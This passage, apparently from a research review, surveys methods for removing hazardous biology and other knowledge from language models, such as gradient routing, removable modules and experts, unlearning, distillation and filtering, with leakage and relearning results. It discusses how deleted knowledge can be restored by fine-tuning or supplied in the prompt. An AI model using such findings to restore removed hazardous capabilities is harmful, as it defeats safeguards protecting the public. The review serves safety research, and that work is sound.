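*leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for that loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens SGTM saw*

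In one run, the SGTM model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, and its loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000. The leakage was 0.965 / 144, or about 0.7%. For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Smaller models had higher leakage. By this definition, filtering always has a leakage of 100%, because a model trained on filtered data learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

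These figures may be too low. Deleting weights can push the probabilities of Spanish words so far down that the model appears to have forgotten more than it has. In their main results, Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting one number for each token in the vocabulary, but left the correction out of the leakage measurement. The measurement also covers only what the model can do immediately after deletion. The remaining weights might still hold knowledge of Spanish that a little retraining would make usable, but the relearning test was on the biology model, not this one.

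They also looked for absorption directly by measuring which weights each language would change without masking. Spanish mainly affected the reserved weights. But the other weights received updates of fairly similar size from both languages, so update size doesn't explain why so little Spanish leaked.

Cloud and colleagues ran a more demanding test on a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half. Then they trained a new decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from the second half alone. For 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time, so the second half lacked most of the information about those digits. This is meaningful because, without routing, a code learned from one group of digits also works well for the other.

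Their largest language model, with 0.7 billion parameters, gave weaker evidence. They routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous-biology text and by 1.94 on general text, so the damage was not specific to biology at first. After the researchers briefly trained the model on general text to repair it and retrained it on two biology passages, the loss was still 0.18 higher on hazardous-biology text and 0.03 higher on general text. The biology increase was almost as large when they excluded the 20 routed words from the calculation, which suggests that the neurons had absorbed more than those words.

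### Removable modules in larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to every MLP for each specialist subject. In an 800-million-parameter model, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each subject's modules can be switched on or off independently, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

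With complete labels, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering out its subject, and the removal held up about as well when the researchers retrained the models on roughly half a million tokens of the missing subject. A simpler method, which trains a model on filtered text and then adds a small LoRA adapter for each subject, matched these results. GRAM did better than both when half the training data had no labels. The researchers scored removal by the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss, so a lower score means better removal. GRAM scored 0.60 on the deleted subjects, and both filtering and LoRA scored 0.85. Some of GRAM's score comes from general language ability, which helps with any text, but 0.60 is still far from complete removal.

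At every size, GRAM stayed close to the filtered model, and its performance on the deleted subject fell further behind an ordinary model's as the models grew. But in a blog post about the work, Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects in absolute terms. They trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above.

Knowledge meant for a removable part of a model doesn't necessarily end up there. *Pristine Models* (2026), which gives image generators a detachable branch for unsafe content, reports that the branch isolates this content poorly unless training explicitly enforces the separation.

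These methods require training from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to move hazardous knowledge after ordinary training. They use mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts. They add new experts, train only these and the router on hazardous text, and later delete the new experts. Some of the knowledge stays in the original experts and shared weights, so they also apply a light round of RMU. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology rose from 32.4% after removal to 42.8% after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. With the best competing method, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But Jin and colleagues reattach the removable experts during this fine-tuning and delete them again afterwards. Someone who downloads the public version would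 fine-tune it without those experts, so the result is only weak evidence about deliberate attempts to restore the knowledge.

### Entanglement and damage to other knowledge

SGTM might make later unlearning less harmful by separating subjects inside the model, even if a developer never deletes the reserved weights. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this with six 254-million-parameter models trained on the same Wikipedia text. Each model used SGTM for a different share of training: the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. All the weights were left in place.

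To check that the models differed as intended, they averaged each article's vectors in the final layer and measured how far the biology articles were from the rest. One of the three measures compares the spread within each group with the distance between the groups. By all three measures, more SGTM separated biology further from other subjects, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%.

They then applied three unlearning methods to every model, none of which used information about how the models had been trained. They compared the damage to other subjects when each model's biology loss had risen by 0.4. A version of gradient ascent did about four times less damage in the most separated models than in the ordinary one. RMU also did about four times less, but it did very little damage to any of the models, and the model with 20% SGTM did as well as the most separated ones. The third method,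 which pushes the weights away from their original values, did only 1.3 times less damage in the most separated models, and the margins of error overlapped.

This is better evidence than earlier comparisons that changed the data or the unlearning algorithm. Still, Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may change more than entanglement. It also gathers biology into a few weights, so location could explain part of the benefit. The models with the most SGTM probably also knew less biology to begin with, since Shilov and colleagues' model, which used the same reserved part, had an 85% penalty. An increase of 0.4 may therefore not mean the same amount of forgetting in each model. Wybitul and colleagues did not test whether the biology was harder to relearn.

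### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

An opposing view is that networks don't organize themselves by capability. Training rewards good predictions, and the weights that help predict a paper on viruses also help predict a textbook on cells or a news report about vaccines. "Virology" is then our name for one of the many things these shared weights make possible, and the network has no separate virology part to delete. If so, removing a capability permanently would require rebuilding much of the network, and there may never be a robust unlearning method that takes little compute.

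This is plausible for ordinary training, and SGTM doesn't contradict it, since SGTM has to force the separation. The best evidence comes from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025). They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two were almost indistinguishable. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the oracle did. A randomly initialized model trained to imitate the same oracle relearned slowly. The same happened when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model but keep addition and subtraction.

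Two models can therefore behave alike even if one keeps most of what it needs to recover a capability. Another possible remedy is to unlearn the capability by any standard method, then train a fresh model to imitate the resulting model. The fresh model copies the behaviour without inheriting the old weights. In some of Lee and colleagues' tests, it resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

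Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by imitation:

*damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise*

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.8 and a noise value of 0.5 give 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.35. A larger α destroys more of the old structure, but the repair takes longer. At the strongest settings, the method matched the robustness of perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

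The result depends on how well the first step worked, because the new model also imitates whatever the unlearning left behind or damaged. The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model from which the researchers tried to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. Relearning slowed, but accuracy on MMLU fell by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

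*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also avoids giving the capability a location. It filters out medical text and, every 50 training steps, adds one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of that text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to reach an unfiltered model's loss on such papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. Filtering alone gave very little protection in this test, so the phrase "as robust as filtering" can mislead. In the Wikipedia experiment, which used different text and a different target, the strictly filtered model needed 92 million biology tokens to reach that target.

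### Dual-use knowledge without clean labels

The case for gradient routing over filtering depends largely on training data being hard to label accurately. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of the text it flags is hazardous. Using it as a filter would discard more than 8% of the training data.

Better filters could weaken this case. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, which does less harm to other abilities. For their largest models, token filtering made learning medicine 7,000 times less efficient in compute. They also found that filtering can work with noisy labels if the developer trains with enough compute.

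The tests with missing labels are also easier for routing than real data would be. Cloud, Shilov, Roland and their colleagues mostly removed labels at random, so some examples of every kind stayed labelled. A real classifier may miss every document of a certain kind, such as laboratory notes that never name the pathogen. Absorption might still confine what the model learns from these documents to the reserved weights, as it did with "Oregon", but only if the model processes them much as it does the labelled text. Roland and colleagues list such non-random errors as an open question.

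Some knowledge has no correct label. Knowing how a virus enters a cell helps in designing both vaccines and weapons. If the developer labels this knowledge as dangerous, the public model loses useful medical knowledge, and if not, the model keeps part of what a weapon requires. SGTM's 38% penalty on subjects related to biology shows that the loss of useful knowledge can be large even when the method works. In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic says that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly, and that it has not used GRAM in its Claude models.

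Removing knowledge from a model doesn't stop a user from supplying it in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is. A capable model that has kept its general knowledge of biology could read a paper on the missing subject and reason from it.
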